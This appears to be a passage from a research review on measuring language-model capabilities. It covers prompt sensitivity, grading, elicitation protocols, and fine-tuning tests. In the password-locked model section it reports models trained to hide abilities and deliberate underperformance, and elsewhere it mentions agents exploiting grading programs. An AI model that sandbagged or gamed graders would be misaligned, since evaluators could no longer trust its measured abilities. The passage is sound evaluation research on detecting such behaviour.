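Another example from the same study suggests that some of the improvement may have come from making answers easier to grade. A GSM8K problem asks how many trees Tom has left after ten years of planting and felling. Model D worked it out correctly and ended with "Therefore, Tom has 91 trees left after 10 years". The grading program took the last number in the text, which was 10, and marked the answer wrong. The optimised prompt told the model to highlight the final answer at the end. The model solved the problem correctly again, and this time the program found the 91.

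In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of error explains much of the sensitivity in earlier studies. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, putting each question in 12 templates, and graded the responses both conventionally and with a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini was given the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and judged whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

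On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across the templates under conventional grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of four open models also became much more alike across templates. The average Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

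For the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the permitted options, whereas the judge graded the model's written response. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model answer in its own way rather than from better grading. The mathematics benchmark MATH allows a cleaner comparison because both methods graded written answers. A carefully written program that recognised equivalent formulas produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both. This supports Hua's argument and also means that good grading doesn't always need a language model.

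Even with better grading, some answers changed with the prompt. For each benchmark, people checked one model's responses to 50 questions. On ARC-Challenge, 86 per cent of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates, but on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond only 52 per cent did. An average score can stay almost constant while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, as the Wharton group also found when it varied the politeness of its prompts. These changes matter to a user who needs the answer to one particular question, even though someone comparing models can ignore them.

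Results can also depend on the judge's own prompt. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a judge 100 versions of its instructions, and the order of four similar models changed in 36 per cent of them. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average τ of only 0.18 between rankings from different judge prompts on SQuAD v2, a reading test, but no reversals on MTBench, a set of conversations. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results from a second judge model, which is reassuring, but this doesn't show whether rewording the judge's instructions would change them.

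How much a misread answer matters depends on how the model will be used. A person reading the answer about Tom's trees would have seen the right number. A program that expects data in a fixed format fails if the model adds an explanation, so SAP has good reason to count that as a failure. But a benchmark misleads its readers if it reports this failure to follow the format as weak mathematics.

### Typos, stray quotation marks and newer models

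A well-edited benchmark prompt is unlike much of what people type. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, damaged or altered existing test questions in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos and spaces, split words, put quotation marks or blank lines around the text, inserted irrelevant personas and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many points the models lost to the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

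| Model | Typos and spacing | Added symbols or blank lines | Personas and other additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Apart from GPT-5, these models handled paraphrases well, which agrees with Hua's results, but they handled typing errors less well. The figures are somewhat pessimistic because Romanou and colleagues took the worst change in each group, and because running GPT-5 with minimal reasoning probably made it more sensitive to prompt changes. For damaged words, a chain of thought reduced Opus 4.5's average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

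To separate hard questions from unstable answers, *Brittlebench* splits the variance of the results in two:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two models can both get the usual score of 50 per cent for different reasons. One always gets the same half of the questions right, whatever the wording, so all the variance in Y is V_item. The other gets every question right under half of the wordings, so all the variance is V_prompt. V_prompt made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and over a quarter for the two commercial models. These shares are upper limits because each test ran only once, and some answers may have changed by chance.

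Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63 per cent of cases. This figure includes small changes, since a swap between any of the five pairs of neighbouring models is enough to count, and one such swap gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Split words and extra spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, so they typically moved a model or two by a place. Quotation marks and blank lines changed the rankings more, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

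### Where rankings mostly hold

The German state printer, the Bundesdruckerei, runs a benchmark to help public authorities choose a model, and its staff checked how far the results depended on their prompt. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) had 15 models summarise 850 EU legal documents using three prompts. The first was generic, the second was the benchmark's usual prompt, which gives the model a role and some context, and the third asked for four specific sections.

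More specific prompts raised the average score from 0.673 to 0.681 and then 0.694, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the median model, the best and worst prompts were 0.034 apart, which is about 14 per cent of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Rankings under different prompts had an average Kendall's τ of 0.68, which means that about 84 per cent of the 105 pairs among the fifteen models kept their order. Some models moved by as many as seven places, but mostly in the middle of the ranking, where many had nearly the same score. The strong and weak groups stayed the same.

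The 14 per cent figure depends on the choice of models and prompts as much as on how sensitive the models are to the prompt. The smallest model had about one billion weights and the largest self-hosted ones had 70 billion, so their scores were bound to differ widely. Three sensible prompts are unlikely to include the best or the worst one. In Aali's study, the corresponding ratio is about a quarter (a typical gain of 6 points compared with a 23-point gap between the best and worst models under HELM's prompt), so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

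Averaging over many subjects also makes a ranking more stable. Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models with 100 templates on MMLU, which has questions from 57 subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. But within a single subject, a typical model scored about 10 points higher with its best template than with its worst. A template that suits a model in law may not suit it in chemistry, so much of c(m, p) cancels out in the overall score. This doesn't help a hospital that cares only about the medical questions.

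So the prompt is unlikely to make a weak model look better than a much stronger one, as long as the grading is sound and the prompt doesn't prevent some of the models from reasoning. But it can easily change the order of models that score within a few points of each other, as the top models on a leaderboard often do. It's uncertain how far this applies to the latest models, because the strongest models in the studies that varied the test questions were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and both have successors.

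### Average, best or everything in between

If one prompt isn't enough, evaluators have to decide how to combine the results from several. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on who will use the result:

| Score | What it tells the reader | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | How the models respond to this particular request | The prompt may suit some models better than others |
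| Average over wordings | What to expect from a wording picked at random | It hides how often a wording fails |
| Best prompt for each model | What a developer can get after a search | It rises with the number of prompts tried, partly by luck |
| Full distribution | How results vary from poor wordings to good ones | It needs more runs and a fair set of wordings |

A model's best score can be far above its average across instructions. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b reached 74 per cent with its best instruction, which tied it for first place among 16 models, but it averaged 17 per cent over all instructions. A company that builds a rhyming tool around one fixed instruction can use the best score, but the average is a much closer guide for someone who types requests by hand. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, the best result multiplied by one minus the gap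 between best and average. For Falcon that gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32. It suits a product that needs both high performance and reliability, but readers can't recover the best or average score from it.

The full distribution keeps all this information, and the main objection to it used to be the cost. Polo and colleagues reduced the cost with a model from educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

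Here θᵢ measures how good template i is, and βⱼ measures how hard question j is. A program tests the model on a small sample of the template–question pairs, estimates θ and β from the results, and predicts the rest. On MMLU, this gave accurate estimates for 100 templates with the computation needed for two ordinary evaluations. Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median score across templates as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what a user unfamiliar with prompting might get.

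Such a distribution comes close to measuring discoverability directly. Suppose a model counts as exhibiting a capability if it scores at least 80 per cent. If it reaches that score with 30 of the 100 templates, D(S, C, B) is 0.3 for a person who picks one of those templates at random and tries only once. This estimate is only as realistic as the templates, and people don't choose their words at random.

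A model's best score across prompts is the easiest to abuse. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) studied six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search and sorting, on a leaderboard that lets developers supply their own prompts. They used language models to help write about 40 plausible prompts for each of 11 tasks. Most of the models had published scores above their median for these prompts. One model rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could rank first if it was given its best prompts and the others their worst. Nobody submits results that way, but a company comparing its own model with competitors' could do something similar without reporting any false numbers.

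The developers may not have intended any of this, since it is natural to publish the prompt that worked best during development. But models' best scores are comparable only if the same effort went into finding a prompt for each model, and Aali and colleagues warn that benchmarks should report that effort. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that when several prompts have similar average scores, small fluctuations can change which one ranks first.

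Scores from a natural prompt and an optimised one therefore measure different things, and there is a good case for publishing both, as ARC Prize does with its two test setups. The natural prompt's score estimates what a person will get by asking in ordinary words, while the optimised prompt's score is closer to the limit of what the model can do. That limit matters more to an engineer building a product or an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities.

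## How can an evaluator tell a missing capability from a missed prompt?

When a model scores badly on a test for dangerous abilities, an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the model lacks the capability or the test failed to bring it out. Evaluators usually rule out other explanations for the low score, starting with the easiest to check. They read the records of the failed runs, repair the test setup, change the instructions and examples, allow more attempts and better tools, and finally fine-tune the model. If the score jumps after any of these steps, the first result was probably too low.

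Two public guides describe this work. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, published its guidelines in March 2024. METR labels the collection they belong to version 0.1, but in July 2026 NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, was still referring readers to METR's protocol for testing agents. The other guide is *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a checklist that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced in July 2025. Its steps include choosing a baseline, running a small pilot, keeping test answers out of the training data, and reporting techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

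UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would have. That figure covers elicitation techniques in general and doesn't measure the effect of following the checklist. METR (2024) had not yet run a full evaluation by its own method, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

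### Reading the failed runs

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts, which record everything an agent wrote and did during a run. Several agents often gave up on difficult tasks, and about 30 per cent of their messages contained something like "The task can't be solved with the information provided". The instructions required a tool call on every turn, but two agents made one on fewer than half of their turns. A test score counts all of these runs simply as failures.

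METR asks evaluators to read every run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why it did. They then sort the failures:

| Type of failure | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix the problem and rerun the task, repair the run and let it continue, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept | Try to improve the model on practice tasks, but let any failures in the final test stand |
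| Tradeoff | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or work on it in the practice tasks and let later failures stand |

A failure is probably spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, and if the model keeps erring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are may need only one more sentence in its instructions. If it overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others, it probably has poor judgement, which one more sentence won't fix.

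Evaluators develop their fixes on practice tasks to avoid tailoring them to the final test. They continue until they have dealt with every major type of failure, or until they have fixed the five most important and new ones keep appearing. If the model then does much better on the practice tasks than on the final ones, the fixes may have been too specific to the practice tasks.

Counting spurious failures as successes is quick but gives a generous score. Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 50 through faulty reasoning, and stops on the other 20 to wait for a confirmation that never comes. Counting those 20 as successes gives a score of 50 per cent. But the agent solved only 30 of the 80 tasks it didn't stop on. If it did equally well on the other 20 after a fix, it would solve seven or eight of them, for a score of about 38 per cent. METR warns that treating failures as spurious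 can lead to overestimates. An evaluator checking whether a model is safe to release may prefer to overestimate its abilities, but a customer choosing a product would not.

Evaluators also need to read the transcripts of successful runs. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its transcripts and found agents that had come across solutions to the tasks or exploited the grading program. Without this check, an evaluator who keeps changing the setup until the score rises may have only made cheating easier without knowing it.

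### Repairing the test setup

Some faults are easier to see in the pattern of scores than in a single transcript. An agent should succeed on most easy tasks and on fewer as they get harder. If it fails even the easy ones, METR suspects a problem with the elicitation. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, are another warning sign, because the agent may be crashing or the instructions may have two reasonable readings. The software that deleted models' reasoning on ARC-AGI-3 was a fault of this kind, although the clue came from outside the test.

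A new setup doesn't always change the results much. When METR (2026) moved its tests to Inspect, the UK institute's open-source evaluation software, and revised its tasks, it recalculated how long a task each of 14 models could complete. The new estimates generally fell within the earlier margins of error. However, METR left out 19 models it had measured before, partly because some would have needed significant changes to the software that handles their tool calls. The setup may have mattered most for those models.

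### Removing demands that the test adds

Even a working test can require more than the capability it is meant to measure. In psychology studies, for example, young children may get a question about a story wrong because they don't understand the question. Psychologists call such extra difficulties *task demands*. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether task demands affect weak models more than strong ones, using 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights.

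In the demanding version of one grammar test, the prompt contained two sentences, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and the model had to answer 1 or 2 to indicate which was more correct. In the easier version, the researchers asked no question and just checked whether the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability. A small model may do this reliably and still be unable to answer the question, like the tiny model that answered "yes" to every logic problem even though its probabilities mostly separated valid from invalid conclusions.

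Hu and Frank made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given answers. Where they had percentages, they measured the gap between the two versions as

gap = log [p(easy) / (1 − p(easy))] − log [p(hard) / (1 − p(hard))]

where p is the share of correct answers. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 80 per cent counts the same as a rise from 80 to 94, because each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four. The gap tended to shrink as models got larger, and a statistical test supported this for every domain except the trick questions. The easier versions also showed abilities earlier in training. The Pythia models were an exception, with gaps that hardly changed with size.

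The trick questions also show that making a test easier can raise a model's score through guessing alone. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. A model that has to choose between these two answers will be right half the time by guessing, but if it has to write its own, a guess will almost never be right. Small models were slightly more likely to give the correct answer than the tempting one, but they were much more likely to write something else. The large gap between their scores on the two versions is therefore poor evidence of a hidden ability to reason. The grammar test is more convincing because both versions offered two options, so guessing helped equally in each.

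This approach requires access to the model's probabilities, so Hu and Frank tested no closed commercial models. Their results also suggest that the problem should be smaller for today's strongest models, at least when the demands are as simple as answering 1 or 2. Long tasks have other demands, such as keeping track of earlier steps and finishing within a budget.

### More attempts and a larger budget

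In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested how models perform when given more inference compute. The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, evaluators typically allow about 64,000 tokens per question. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, 78 times as many. On the research-level problems of FrontierMath, they raised the limit from 1 million to 10 million. They also summarised older parts of a run's record when it grew too long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers per run.

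Scores on both benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limits, as did scores on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. Newer models usually achieved more with the large budgets than older ones did, so an evaluator who keeps last year's limit may underestimate newer models by more than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what such techniques can bring out.

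Repeated submissions improved results on all five benchmarks in the main experiment, but the feedback determines what those results measure. In one condition, the model was told after each submission whether it was right, while in the other it saw only "Your answer has been saved". With feedback, a model can succeed by guessing until it is told it is right. If every new guess had an independent 1 per cent chance of being right, a hundred guesses would include a correct one 63 per cent of the time. That helps a programmer whose tests reject every wrong answer, but not a patient who can't tell which of a hundred diagnoses is correct.

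### Password-locked models: a test with a known answer

If all these steps leave the score unchanged, the evaluator still can't tell whether the methods were too weak or the model lacks the capability. To test the methods, Greenblatt and colleagues built models with deliberately hidden capabilities. METR recommends this as a check on evaluators' procedures.

For the programming test, the researchers started with a Deepseek model that had 7 billion weights and was good at code. They trained it to write good programs if the prompt began and ended with a password, the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Otherwise it had to imitate Pythia-1B, a much weaker model. Many of the training prompts for the weak behaviour contained a different sentence, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that only the right password would work. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked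 model without the password and compared its new score with the ceiling, which was its score when given the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing programs and solving mathematics problems, training the model many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Using 512 demonstrations instead of four made little difference. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer is easy to memorise and contains little information about how to answer other questions.

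In a fourth task, the model had to explain what was wrong with a faulty program. A few demonstrations helped, but the score stayed well below the ceiling however many were used. The quality of the demonstrations, rather than the lock, was probably the reason. The researchers had used reinforcement learning to train the strong behaviour for this task, and it was better than anything the model could learn by imitating the reference explanations. When the demonstrations came from the strong model itself, the locked model came very close to the ceiling.

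The quality of the demonstrations limits what fine-tuning can reveal. When fine-tuned on examples from the weaker model Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama itself but often remained far below their full ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of some real evaluations, such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities, which fine-tuned it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a model is better at a task than every available demonstrator, training it to imitate them may hide the difference.

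An evaluator who can recognise good answers but not write them can try reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers and trained on the best 64, repeating this up to 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining faults. It worked much less well on mathematics, where the model was imitating Pythia-1B and almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. The prompt optimiser MIPROv2 also needs some successes to build on.

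In a control experiment, fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers should have recovered nothing, but it raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. Some of the unlocking may therefore happen because any training disturbs the lock. The effect was small compared with the effect of good demonstrations, and it was strongest after much longer training.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) followed up this work by comparing fine-tuning with other methods on models with hidden capabilities. Prompting was enough to recover performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their MMLU model to give poor answers even when the prompt contained a correct example, so whether prompting works depends on how the capability was hidden.

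### Why a planted capability may be easier to find

Earlier work found that fine-tuning often makes shallow changes that are easy to undo, so a capability locked by fine-tuning may be easy to recover. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models on the toy task of applying simple functions in sequence to four digits. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, but they still needed few overall.

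Other differences are harder to test on toy models. A password sets a simple rule for when to perform well, whereas a natural capability may depend on context in a much more complicated way. The researchers also trained the strong behaviour specifically for each task, which made good answers unusually salient for the locked model. A model trained only on a lot of relevant text may have no such ready-made behaviour. The weak answers were also attempts to imitate good ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to improve, but a natural model might never make a relevant attempt.

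Models may also underperform on purpose, and Greenblatt and colleagues consider their results more informative about this than about accidental failures. When an evaluator has simply missed the right prompt, one demonstration may be far too few to reveal the capability.

### Does fine-tuning reveal a capability or teach it?

The main objection to fine-tuning as a test is that, given enough examples, it can teach a model a task the model couldn't do before. A high score after training then shows only that the model can learn. The password experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know the model already has the capability. With an ordinary model, the evaluator has to judge whether the capability was already there, based on how much training the model needed and what the training examples contained.

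Improvement that spreads to other subjects suggests that the model already had the capability. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model's performance in each subject area of MMLU behind a different password, then trained it on demonstrations from only one area. Scores usually rose in the other areas too, by varying amounts. They locked another model on both programming and mathematics, and training on one also unlocked the other. Demonstrations of programming contain no solutions to geometry problems, so most of what the model needed for geometry must already have been in its weights. A lack of transfer would be harder to interpret, because the model might have the capability in each subject but need separate demonstrations to bring it out.

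Another clue is how small a change is enough to bring out the capability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters (weights). Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50 per cent of the performance gap between the original model and one with every parameter trained, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The pattern held across several model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

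If a model can suddenly translate or solve equations after training changes only a hundred of its parameters, a rough calculation suggests that the capability was already there. At 32 bits each, a hundred parameters hold at most 3,200 bits, as much as 400 characters of plain text. Everything that distinguishes the trained model from the original has to fit into that space, which is too small for a French vocabulary or a course in algebra. The model must therefore be drawing on the billions of weights that didn't change. The same 3,200 bits could hold a prompt of 200 tokens from a vocabulary the size of Falcon's, so such a small amount of training looks more like giving the model an instruction than teaching it a new skill.

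But some new knowledge also takes few bits to store. The random genetic codes that Lin and colleagues gave to models assign each of 64 DNA triplets to an amino acid or a stop signal. With 21 possibilities for each triplet, a code takes about 281 bits. A model already able to translate DNA could in principle store a new code in a few hundred parameters, even at one bit each. That change would add information that was not in the weights before. Ten thousand parameters can store much more, so the 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence of an existing capability than the 50 per cent figure.

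A score can also rise without any knowledge of the subject. Imagine a base model that gets no credit on a four-option test because it writes sentences instead of letters. If it learns only to write a single letter, it will score about 25 per cent by guessing. If full training brings it to 50 per cent, learning the format accounts for half of the gain. An evaluator can check for this by training a second copy on answers in the right format but in random order. That copy's gains can't come from the content of the answers. The 2025 study describes only a "potential route" to distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

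### Measuring what the model had to learn

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn the amount of learning into a quantity in bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record how surprising the correct answer is to it:

ℓᵢ = −log₂ P(correct answer to example i)

An answer with a probability of 50 per cent costs 1 bit, and a certain answer costs nothing. If L is the average cost of new examples after training, the *excess description length* is

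EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both finish training at 0.2 bits. The first model reaches that level after three examples, so its EDL is 3 × 0.8, or 2.4 bits. The second improves evenly over 500 examples, so its excess averages 0.4 bits and its EDL is 200 bits. Their scores before and after training are the same, but the second model had to learn far more from the examples.

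If the model already has the capability, the total should be small, and each additional example should add less than the one before. Donoway and colleagues explain this with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all sensible replies. A single example shows the model which kind of reply to give, but doesn't teach it to add. When a task requires several new pieces of knowledge, each example can at first add more than the one before, because the model can't do well on new questions until it has seen most of the pieces.

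They also tested this idea in a case where they knew what the model had learned. They first taught models a skill, such as multiplication in one notation, then measured how much information the models needed to learn a related task. Prior teaching reduced this amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern changed from one typical of teaching to one typical of elicitation. The experiments behind the theory used models with up to 14 billion weights and tasks in arithmetic and reasoning.

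This is probably the most promising way to answer the objection, but it doesn't give a yes-or-no result. The number of bits depends on the training method, so an evaluator can compare only models trained in the same way. Learning the answer format causes a quick early improvement that can look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues advise counting only the answer itself. So far the theory covers training on demonstrations but not reinforcement learning. The multiplication test also suggests that revealing and teaching are two ends of a scale. A model that can multiply but can't yet do a related task may need only a few more bits, and whether it already had the second capability is partly a matter of definition.

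Even when fine-tuning clearly elicits a capability the model already had, it doesn't provide a prompt that would do the same. Password-locked models have such a prompt by design, but an ordinary model may show the capability after a small change to its weights and not in response to any prompt that anyone would write. Under the definition based on reasonable prompts, the model would then lack the capability. How much this matters depends on who can train the model. If a company keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, the fine-tuned score may be well above anything customers could reach with a prompt. If the weights are public or stolen, a capability that appears after fine-tuning on one demonstration is almost as accessible as one that takes a good prompt, whether the training revealed it or taught it.

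## What must be shown before saying that a model can or cannot do something?

Repairing a test setup, allowing more attempts or fine-tuning the model can each show that a low score was wrong. None of them can show that it was right, because the next thing an evaluator tries might still work. This is because "can" and "cannot" are claims of different kinds. Let C be the class of reasonable prompts, s(p) the share of representative inputs on which the model succeeds with prompt p, and τ the success rate that counts as having the capability. Then

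can: s(p) ≥ τ for at least one p in C

cannot: s(p) < τ for every p in C

One good prompt is enough to establish the first claim. The second claim is about every prompt in C, and nobody can try them all. An evaluator who tries n prompts learns only the best result among those n, and the best result in C is at least as high, apart from measurement error. Branwen's maxim about sampling rests on this asymmetry, but it leaves open how strongly a failed search supports the second claim, which depends on how rare the working prompts are.

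### What a hundred failures prove

Suppose that 1 per cent of reasonable prompts work and that an evaluator draws prompts from C at random. Each draw has a 99 per cent chance of failing, so the chance that 100 draws all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The evaluator needs 299 draws for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one prompt that works.

If 299 randomly drawn prompts all fail, the evaluator can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 per cent of such prompts work, but not that none does. If one prompt in 10,000 works, all 299 draws will fail 97 per cent of the time. Yet if a million users try one random prompt each, about a hundred will succeed.

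Bayes' rule gives the effect of failed prompts on the evaluator's beliefs. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the model has the capability. If 1 per cent of prompts would work on a model that has it, that probability falls to 27 per cent after 100 failures and to 5 per cent after 299. If only one prompt in 10,000 would work, 299 failures lower it to just 49 per cent.

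These figures apply to someone who picks prompts blindly, and a searcher who learns from failures can do better. Suppose a prompt works only if its writer gets seven yes-or-no choices right, such as whether to ask for written reasoning and whether to include an example. One combination in 128 works, and 100 random tries will all miss it 46 per cent of the time. But if the score rises with each correct choice, a searcher can change one choice at a time, keep the changes that help, and reach the working prompt in at most eight tries. Optimisers such as GEPA use this kind of partial progress.

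A real evaluator can also do worse than the random searcher, because a hundred versions of a prompt written by one person tend to leave out the same thing. There is no agreed way to sample at random from the prompts someone might reasonably write, so "1 per cent of prompts" has a definite meaning only after the evaluator specifies how to generate them.

### What the best of fifty scores proves

One working prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, but an evaluator who picks that prompt by its score will tend to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose 50 prompts each have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and the evaluator tests each one on its own 100 fresh questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or 4.9 points. The highest of 50 independent scores is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, which is about 71 per cent. If the threshold is 70 per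 cent, at least one prompt will pass by luck roughly seven times in ten.

The effect is smaller if all the prompts are tested on the same 100 questions. An easy set of questions raises every score, so it doesn't give any one prompt an advantage. If ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the questions, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.75, it falls from 11 points to 5.5.

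Scoring the winning prompt on held-out questions, which played no part in choosing it, removes the bias, so its expected score is the true 60 per cent. A single result will still vary by about 5 points either way. Held-out questions give a reliable estimate of how well this prompt works, but they don't rule out a better one.

People also select their successes informally. Someone who posts one impressive answer after fifty attempts has shown that the model can produce that answer, but not that it can do the task. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and prints random tokens. With enough attempts, it would produce any answer, but crediting it with every capability would be absurd.

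### Which prompts are reasonable?

A correct answer also doesn't show that a model can do a task if the prompt supplies the solution. In one of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

Greenblatt's definition excludes this prompt as unreasonable, since the prompt effectively provides the capability. Other cases are harder:

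- *A demonstrated procedure.* Worked examples like those for Web of Lies give away the method but not the answers. Success with them is good evidence that a model can follow the method, but weaker evidence that it could have found one.
- *Background facts.* A list of the abbreviations that teachers use tells the school secretary's model what the notes mean. It seems reasonable if the task is to write clear messages, but not if the task is to work out the abbreviations.
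- *A machine-made string.* Ten tokens from a vocabulary of about 65,000, such as Falcon's, can carry nearly 160 bits, enough in principle for the answers to more than 150 yes-or-no questions. If a program has tuned such a string on the test questions, a high score may reflect the string's contents.
- *A tool.* A model that writes and runs a program to solve a maze has solved it with help. Whether the help is fair depends on whether the people who will use the model can also give it such a tool.

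Two checks can narrow the disagreement over whether the model or the prompt supplied the answers. Evaluators can fix the prompt before choosing the test questions, so that it can't contain their answers. They can also give the same prompt to a model known to lack the capability. If that model does just as well, the prompt probably supplied most of what the task required. If it fails, the result is less conclusive, because the model may be too weak to use the help in the prompt.

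If people still disagree about whether an aid is "reasonable", it is often better to include the aid in the task description than to argue about the word. For example, "the model can translate French words with a dictionary" is a good claim, and it is clearly different from the claim that the model knows French.

### When does success count as ability?

Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning hold, without stating it, roughly the view that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. Background conditions are everything apart from the model's weights and architecture, including the prompt, the way the software samples words, and any filters or tools. This view allows a distinction between *competence*, what the model is able to do, and *performance*, what it does on a given occasion. In their running example, Kevin can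 tell Ming vases from forgeries, and he keeps this ability even when he makes mistakes in a badly lit room.

Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success under some conditions isn't enough to show an ability. Kevin might have seen all the test vases before and memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting the vases by their condition, which works only because these forgeries happen to be in worse shape. They cite a similar case from 2019, when McCoy and colleagues examined BERT's high scores on a test of whether premises entail a conclusion. Much of BERT's success came from crude rules, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples for which those rules gave the wrong answer.

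Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model is able to do a task if there are background conditions under which this statement reliably holds:

if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at the task, the output succeeds at the task

Saying that a model "tries" to do a task is shorthand and doesn't assume that it has intentions. Under one proposed test for trying, the output should change when the part of the input that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. For 23 + 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, while replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. A model told to output 57 fails the first half of this test. A model told to print a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second half, even when it happens to print 57. Evaluators discard the outputs that fail and calculate the success rate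 on the rest.

If a model refuses 80 of 100 requests and succeeds on 18 of the other 20, its raw score is 18 per cent, but it succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction between how often a model tries and how often its attempts succeed to explain why different interventions work. Examples in a prompt can get the model to try the right task, whereas a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly reduces how often it tries, so someone who gets around the refusal can still use the ability. Harding and Sharadin also disagree with HELM's use of one prompt for every model. They think a fair comparison of abilities gives each model the conditions in which it does best, provided that it is really attempting the task.

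They raise several objections to their own account. In translation, almost any change to the text matters, so there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. Behaviour can also fit two explanations equally well, and evaluators may then have to look at the model's internal states. A harder case is a model whose safety training works so well that it never tries to produce hate speech under any prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but it seems wrong to call it able. One fix they consider is to require a practically available route to success. For a language model, that means a route it has some real probability of taking, so ability becomes a matter of degree.

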